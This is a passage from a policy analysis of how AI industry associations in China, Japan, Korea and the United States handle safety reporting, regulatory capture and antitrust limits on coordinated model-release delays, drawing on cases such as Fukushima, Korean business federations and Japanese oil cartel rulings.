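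Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has studied China's AI rules, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that regulation of frontier AI mainly depends on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". She also said it doesn't require regular attempts to break models' safeguards. A developer could therefore avoid having anything to report by not testing for problems.

### A model that can attack common software

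Suppose a developer finds during testing that its new model can discover serious flaws in a web server used by millions of companies. The developer could report both the flaws, which the server's maintainers can fix, and the model's ability to find more. The table compares what would happen if the developer belonged to the Frontier Model Forum or to the AIIA.

| | American developer in the Forum | Chinese developer in the AIIA |
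|---|---|---|
| Telling the maintainers about the flaws | Customary, often with about 90 days to fix them before publication | Allowed, even if the maintainers are abroad |
| Telling the government about the flaws | Usually voluntary | Encouraged, and compulsory within two days if the flaws are in the developer's own product |
| Telling competitors about the model's ability | Voluntary, with no published deadline | No specific duty |
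| Telling the government about the model's ability | Mostly voluntary, through each company's own contacts | Expected, but with no clear threshold or deadline |
| Protection for the information | Other members may use it only for safety and security | Nobody may normally publish the flaws before a fix, or give them to foreigners other than the product's supplier |
| Who might exploit it | Competitors, government agencies that receive it, and thieves | The same groups, but security agencies are more likely to receive it |

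Chinese rules in force since September 2021 limit what developers can tell competitors abroad about software flaws. A Chinese developer may warn an American company about a flaw in that company's own software, but may not give the unpublished details to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members might be running the same software.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law mostly defines such incidents by the harm they cause, so a model ability that a developer finds in its own laboratory would probably not count. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could mention the ability, but the law exempts them from public records requests.

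The developer has good reason to tell the web server's maintainers quickly, since it probably runs the same software. It has less reason to tell competitors about the model's ability. They might warn their own users, but they would also learn that the model is very good at programming and that a certain training method works. The Forum's limits on how members use shared information help only if other members can tell when someone breaks them, and a researcher can't forget a useful idea when he returns to ordinary work.

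If the developer had released the model after only three days of tests and found the ability a month later, it could still report the ability in either system without mentioning the tests. An association could prevent this by requiring each report to give the dates when the developer first tested for the ability and when it found the ability. But the warning would then be evidence of a breach, and some developers would stop sending warnings. One compromise would be to send competitors the technical details without the company's name and give the dates only to an independent inspector.

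### Who else reads the reports

Spies may read safety information that companies share through a state-run channel. An unfixed flaw in a popular web server is valuable to an intelligence agency, and China's reporting rules can let the state learn of it early. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected these rules, which were then new. This was a reasonable inference from timing. TC260's AI safety group also has a vice-chair from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security.

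The Chinese government has also punished a company for telling others first. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains the program, as security researchers normally do. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. Other Chinese companies probably understood that they should report to the ministry early.

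Defenders of such channels can reply that other governments receive these reports too. American AI companies have voluntary channels to their government, and American agencies have a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use. The National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years. After the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, hackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them.

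No government is a perfectly safe recipient, but an American developer can usually wait until the maintainers have fixed a flaw before telling the government. A Chinese developer must report a flaw in its own product within two days, which is often too short for a fix. Waiting is less useful for keeping a model's ability to find flaws from being misused, because the model keeps that ability after the maintainers have fixed the first ones. A government that knows about the ability could ask to use the model.

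Members with foreign customers may share less with an association if those customers suspect that its secretariat passes everything to an intelligence agency. INPO's arrangement would reduce this risk because the secretariat would be independent of the government, send technical warnings to members and maintainers first, and have to tell the regulator only about breaches that a member had failed to report. The AIIA would find this hard to copy while an institute of the industry ministry runs its secretariat, because the ministry also runs the vulnerability database.

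## Regulatory capture and collusion

A ministry that runs an association's secretariat can use the association for purposes that have little to do with safety, such as collecting information about software flaws or promoting favoured companies. Members can also use it to serve their own interests, for instance by writing rules that only they can afford to follow. Economists usually apply the term "regulatory capture" to the members' influence, but a government can capture an association too, and outsiders can check for signs of both.

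| What to check | Sign that the members have captured the association | Sign that the state is using it for other ends |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules | Staff of the largest firms write them, and officials hardly change them | Officials hand the members a finished text to sign |
| Who pays | A few firms provide most of the income and could close the secretariat by leaving | A ministry pays, or members give money to causes that officials choose |
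| Who is exempt | Existing products and the largest members' usual practices | State-owned firms and companies that officials favour |
| Who is kept out | New or foreign competitors that meet the standard | Firms that have quarrelled with the government |
| What it enforces | Rules that cost outsiders more than members | Rules on subjects officials care about, while safety rules lapse |

No single sign proves capture. Developers' engineers will have to draft parts of any testing standard because few other people know how, so their involvement is weak evidence. A better test is to compare the finished rule with what the largest members were already doing. If a smaller competitor had to change something and none of the largest members did, the rule is probably protecting the largest members.

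### Japanese associations as rule-makers

The best data on what associations do with their rules come from Japan. In *Self-Regulation and the Sanctuary Strategy*, Schaede (1998) compiled a database of 1,153 industry associations in 29 industries, about 9 per cent of the country's total, as of 1990 and 1991. She used the term self-regulation to mean that the leading firms in an industry write its rules of trade and enforce them with their own penalties.

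Besides quality, associations regulated advertising and opening hours and wrote model contracts. They also discussed investment plans, divided up territories, agreed on prices and refused to deal with non-members. Control over distribution gave established firms much of their protection. If wholesalers handle only members' products, a newcomer with a cheaper product can't get it into the shops. In 1995 Kodak accused Fujifilm of using profits from such a closed market at home to subsidize cheap film abroad, and alleged that industry associations helped to keep the market closed. The World Trade Organization found the claims unfounded, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't prove that Fujifilm used it.

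Japanese law did little to stop these practices. The country's Fair Trade Commission pursued open price-fixing, but it treated most other restrictions as "unfair trade practices", for which the only penalty was an order to stop. Schaede (2000) concludes in *Cooperative Capitalism* that established firms effectively governed many Japanese markets. Deregulation had made this easier, because ministries gave up powers in the 1980s and 1990s and the government mostly didn't create independent agencies to take over their monitoring.

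Schaede also tested which associations regulated most actively. She classed 357 of them, about a third, as unusually active, either because the Fair Trade Commission had investigated them or their members for collusion between 1980 and 1995, or because a panel of six government officials had named them as heavily involved in self-regulation and industrial policy. She then rated each industry's rate of technological change from 1 to 3 and estimated how much each one-point increase changed the odds that an association was unusually active.

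One step up the scale of technological change multiplied the odds that an association was unusually active by 2.79, which would raise a one-in-three chance to about 58 per cent. But the effect came entirely from rule-making. Fast technological change had no significant effect on whether the Fair Trade Commission had investigated an association for collusion. Schaede's explanation is that official rules go out of date quickly in such industries, so firms write their own, while a deal on prices would need constant renegotiation.

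The share of member firms with a seat on the board was the strongest predictor, and it predicted both rule-making and collusion. Market concentration did not reliably predict either.

The technology result is weaker than it looks, because the six officials came from ministries trying to promote high-tech industries and may have known those associations better. Schaede also had to measure technological change by American research spending in broad industrial categories. Still, an association of AI developers would plausibly write many rules and find it hard to fix prices. With six or ten members, all on the board, it would also have the structure that made agreements of every kind, including harmful ones, easier in Japan.

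A Japanese court case from 1997 shows how a safety rule can keep a competitor out. An association of air gun makers had limited the power of the guns, which fire plastic pellets. When a company outside the association sold a more powerful gun, the association asked wholesalers and shops to stop selling the company's products. The Tokyo District Court accepted that the limit had a legitimate safety purpose, but ruled the boycott illegal and awarded damages because members were selling guns that broke the same limit. An association of AI developers that urged cloud companies to drop an outsider's uncertified model would face the same question of whether its own members' models met the standard.

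### The power companies and Fukushima

Capture can also prevent a safety rule from being written. Japan's Federation of Electric Power Companies, a private body that represents the big regional utilities, had no authority over nuclear safety. In July 2012, the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima disaster described how the federation influenced the officials responsible for it.

The main regulator belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Regulators and utilities had assured the public and the courts that the reactors were safe. A strict new rule would have cast doubt on those assurances, and opponents might have used it to win lawsuits or shut reactors down. The federation therefore pressed the regulators to leave precautions against severe accidents to the companies and to avoid new requirements for existing reactors. Those precautions were still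 voluntary when the tsunami struck in March 2011.

A committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers developed the standard method for estimating tsunamis. The commission found that the utilities had paid for all of the research, and that 17 of the committee's 30 members and secretaries worked for power companies, the industry's research institute or an affiliate. In 2002, Tokyo Electric used this method to estimate a maximum tsunami of 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, but the tsunami that hit the plant was more than 13 metres high.

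The committee's membership doesn't prove that it chose a low estimate on purpose, since many seismologists also underestimated the danger. But when Tokyo Electric's own staff calculated in 2008 that a wave of over 15 metres was possible, the company asked the same society to study the question further, which gave it a respectable reason to put off building defences.

Other documents released in 2012 show that in the early 1990s officials asked utilities to draft the explanation of why Japan did not need to plan for a long power failure at a nuclear plant, the kind of failure that later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima.

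The commission thought a large part of the problem was that the utilities knew more than the regulators, who came to depend on them and eventually did much of what the utilities wanted. An AI ministry would also start out knowing less than the companies it regulated. But outsiders could have noticed several signs of capture before 2011: who paid for the tsunami standard, who sat on the committee, and which reactors escaped new requirements.

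### The Federation of Korean Industries

In Korea, the government and big business influenced each other through the same association. Leading businessmen founded what became the Federation of Korean Industries in August 1961, three months after Park Chung-hee's coup, with Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chull, as its first chairman. Park needed their factories, and several of them needed his goodwill because they were accused of making illicit profits.

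The members benefited from the relationship. In 1971 the federation's chairman asked Park to help companies that had borrowed heavily from informal moneylenders at very high interest. In August 1972 Park issued an emergency decree that let companies stop repaying these loans for three years and then repay them over five, at less than half the usual interest. Many of the lenders were ordinary households, which had no federation to represent them.

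The government also used the federation to collect money. In the 1980s its chairman, Chung Ju-yung of Hyundai, raised donations for a foundation linked to the next military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan. Chung told a parliamentary hearing in 1988 that companies had at first given willingly but later gave to avoid trouble. They had seen the government break up Kukje, one of the country's largest business groups, in 1985 by having banks cut off its credit. Kukje was deep in debt, but many Koreans believed the government also acted because its chairman had donated too little. The Constitutional Court later ruled the government's action unconstitutional.

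The practice continued under democracy. In 2015 and 2016 the federation arranged for 53 companies to give 77.4 billion won (nearly $70 million) to two new foundations under the influence of Choi Soon-sil, a friend of President Park Geun-hye, the general's daughter. The federation's vice-chairman first said the companies had acted voluntarily, then testified that the president's office had given the orders. The scandal led to Park's removal in March 2017. The courts mostly treated these donations as the result of pressure, but convicted Samsung's Lee Jae-yong of bribing Park through other payments.

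Samsung, Hyundai, SK and LG had left the federation by February 2017. They had paid about three quarters of its dues, and without them it had to cut its staff drastically. They returned in 2023, after it changed its name. The threat of leaving gives large members power over an association, but these four left only after the scandal had made membership embarrassing.

The federation could collect money from dozens of rival companies within days, which made it valuable to whoever controlled the presidency. An AI association that could get every developer to sign a safety pledge as quickly could also get them to hand over user data or suppress answers that embarrassed the government.

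### The signs in the AIIA

The AIIA shows more signs of state control than of capture by its members, though the two are hard to separate because the state and the companies both want the industry to grow. Its vice-chairs have included large private developers and state-owned companies, and a ministry institute runs the secretariat. CAICT and large companies drafted the 2026 convention on AI agents together, and half of its measures are about connecting agents and spreading their use. The companies will profit from these measures, which also carry out government policy, so neither side had much reason to ask for a strict safety test.

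CAICT's position resembles that of Japan's old nuclear regulator. CAICT administers the AIIA, tests its members' models and belongs to a ministry whose job is to promote their industry. A bad result for a leading member would embarrass CAICT, the AIIA and the ministry. This may be one reason CAICT withheld most of the names in its coding tests.

Chinese tests and regulators emphasize content rather than catastrophic misuse, which is another sign of capture. Content control can compete with safety testing for staff and computers, and officials may be more lenient about other requirements when a developer satisfies them on content.

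The evidence on exemptions is less clear. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, did not sign the December 2024 commitments. There is also little evidence that the alliance keeps competitors out. Its rules are weak enough that any developer could meet them. They would become more of a barrier if ministries or state banks began to require CAICT's certificates, and it would then matter a great deal how much of CAICT's income came from the companies it certifies.

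### Promises that companies write themselves

A government that deals with companies one by one can still be captured. The voluntary regimes show signs of this. A signatory's chief executive reportedly circulated the draft of the White House accord, the first White House commitments exempted every existing product, and the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call left risk thresholds and outside evaluation largely to the companies.

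These arrangements have one advantage over an association, because without a common secretariat it is harder to collect money for a president's friend or organise a boycott of an outsider. But large developers can still ask the government for rules that suit them. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, and that nine days later OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Critics said both proposals were partly meant to protect the two companies from smaller rivals.

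The sharpest dispute is over coordinated slowdowns by AI companies. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect their market. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

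Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its terms. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both have to wait four weeks, the lead is still six months, and the leader sells its current model for another month without better competition. If developers have to wait only when their model fails a safety test, and only the leader fails, its lead shrinks to about five months. A company that supports the second rule is more believable when it says it wants safety. Companies could be both sincere and self-interested, so their motives matter less than which developers have to stop and who decides when they can resume.

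### The oil cartel rulings

Competition law is the main legal limit on such agreements. Firms that break it often argue that the government wanted them to, and Japanese courts considered this defence at length.

The ministries had many lawful ways to let competitors cooperate. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* (Yoshikawa, 1983) counts 28 statutes that exempted some cartels from the Antimonopoly Law. Between 1953 and March 1982, companies formed 19,762 cartels under such statutes and only 265 under the exceptions in the Antimonopoly Law itself. Ministries, above all the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), also encouraged cartels through informal guidance. Yoshikawa observes that this guidance was usually exactly what the companies wanted. This fits Miwa and Ramseyer's view that Japanese ministries could rarely force firms to do anything, as in the Sumitomo Metals dispute.

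Even Japan's Fair Trade Commission, which was supposed to stop cartels, showed a sign of capture. By custom, its five commissioners included one official from each of the finance ministry, MITI and the justice ministry. In its first three decades, the commission never sought criminal penalties for a cartel.

That changed in 1974, when the commission asked prosecutors to charge twelve oil companies and their trade association. The companies had agreed on prices during the previous year's oil crisis, when the public was already angry about inflation. In September 1980 the Tokyo High Court convicted the twelve companies and their executives of fixing prices. The executives received suspended sentences of four to ten months, and the fines ranged from 1.5 million to 2.5 million yen, a trivial amount for an oil company.

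The association had set how much oil each refinery could process. The court held that this was illegal too, but acquitted the association because it had good reason to believe its conduct was lawful. The court also held that MITI's guidance was generally legal when given to each company separately, but not when it invited companies to act together.

The Supreme Court upheld most of the price-fixing convictions in February 1984 but gave the ministry more scope to guide prices. It held that such guidance could be lawful even without a specific statute, if circumstances required it, the methods were reasonable, and it did not conflict with the basic purpose of the Antimonopoly Law. Companies that merely cooperated with lawful guidance could have a defence. The oil companies had gone further by agreeing on price increases among themselves before taking them to the ministry.

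The order of events could therefore decide a case against AI developers. If a Japanese ministry asked each developer to hold back a dangerous model for four weeks, and each agreed separately, they would have a reasonable defence. Their defence would be much weaker if they met and agreed on the four-week delay before asking the ministry to approve it.

### The carmakers' two-day pledge

Antitrust law also limits the commitments that Chinese associations can organise. On 6 July 2023, during a price war, 16 carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed a pledge organised by their association at an industry forum in Shanghai. One clause committed them to avoid "abnormal" pricing. Two days later the association withdrew that clause because it conflicted with the Anti-Monopoly Law. The rest of the pledge, on matters such as honest advertising, remained in place.

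The association should have expected this. Nine years earlier, *Trade Associations in Asia* (Jephcott and Kemp, 2014) had described trade associations as a focus of antitrust enforcement in Asia, particularly in China, mainly over prices. The market regulator's later objections to the polysilicon producers' plan confirmed that official support for an industry does not protect its agreements from antitrust enforcement. The AIIA's commitments have avoided the problem so far because they do not cover prices, output or release dates, but an effective promise to delay dangerous models would have to cover release dates and so could not avoid it.

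### Could developers lawfully agree to wait?

A common testing method is fairly safe legally in all four countries if outsiders can use it and each developer decides what to do with its results. An agreement not to release new models before 1 March is the riskiest kind, because it limits supply whether or not any model is dangerous. An agreement to hold back only models that fail a test falls in between.

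| Country | What a joint delay might violate | Best argument under existing law |
|---|---|---|
| China | Bans on limiting output and on restricting the development of new products, and a ban on associations organising such agreements | The law exempts some agreements in the public interest, but the companies must prove that competition survives and consumers benefit |
| Japan | The ban on unreasonable restraint of trade, and separate limits on associations | The 1984 ruling allows rare exceptions for conduct consistent with the law's ultimate purpose, and companies can consult the Fair Trade Commission first |
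| Korea | The ban on agreements that restrict production or supply | The Fair Trade Commission can approve some agreements in advance, for example on joint research, but no approved purpose clearly covers a safety delay |
| United States | Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade | A delay that depends on objective tests by an independent auditor is closer to a safety standard than to a cartel |

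The American position has received the most attention. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies the law to four versions of a plan by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities:

- If each company pauses on its own under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as an agreement to restrict output. Courts normally condemn these outright, without weighing their benefits.
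- If each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop when another company's model fails, the effect is similar. But independent, objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits against the harm.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Even a court that weighed benefits might refuse to count safety as one. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in the National Society of Professional Engineers case. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could reply that they would still compete on price and quality and are delaying only models that failed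 a test. That argument is stronger than the engineers' was, but a company might not want to be the first to try it in court.

The White House's approval would not necessarily protect companies from antitrust liability either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that the knowledge or encouragement of federal officials was no defence without authority from Congress. The same rule could apply to the six companies in the White House accord when they meet to set standards.

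Private lawsuits add to the risk, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a suit in September accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, since companies may separately reach the same view about danger. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release dates at all, even when a delay would be wise.

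### What an exemption would need

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that AI companies could collude on release dates, and suggested that competition authorities say which safety agreements they would allow. Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted oppose a formal exemption but would welcome such guidance, for example a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

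Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and warnings about attacks. It would be less reassuring for a joint delay, since a favorable letter from the Justice Department does not stop a subscriber from suing. Congress has considered exemptions. Mills describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 as a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, which would not cover a delay. Senators also tried to add an exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

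An exemption for delays would have to be too narrow for the leaders to use to protect their position. It could cover only models that fail a published test, and last four weeks unless a regulator extends it. It could exclude any discussion of prices, customers or each other's launch plans, since the developers would not need to discuss them. An independent inspector could tell each developer whether it has to wait, and the competition authority could read the inspector's records. Any developer willing to take the test should be able to join on the same terms.

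Close supervision has a precedent in the Covid pandemic, when the American government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries. Officials ran the meetings, and antitrust authorities oversaw the arrangement. But if officials are that involved, it would be simpler to require the tests by law. Developers would then have no agreement to defend under antitrust law, and the association could still help design the tests and inspect the results.

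A national exemption would not protect developers from lawsuits abroad. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices. China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required the companies to coordinate through an official chamber of commerce. A jury found against the companies in 2013, and the damages came to about $150 million. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for Chinese law. Developers that delayed a model on the AIIA's instructions could cite this case in an American court, but they would need the Chinese government to say that it had ordered the delay.
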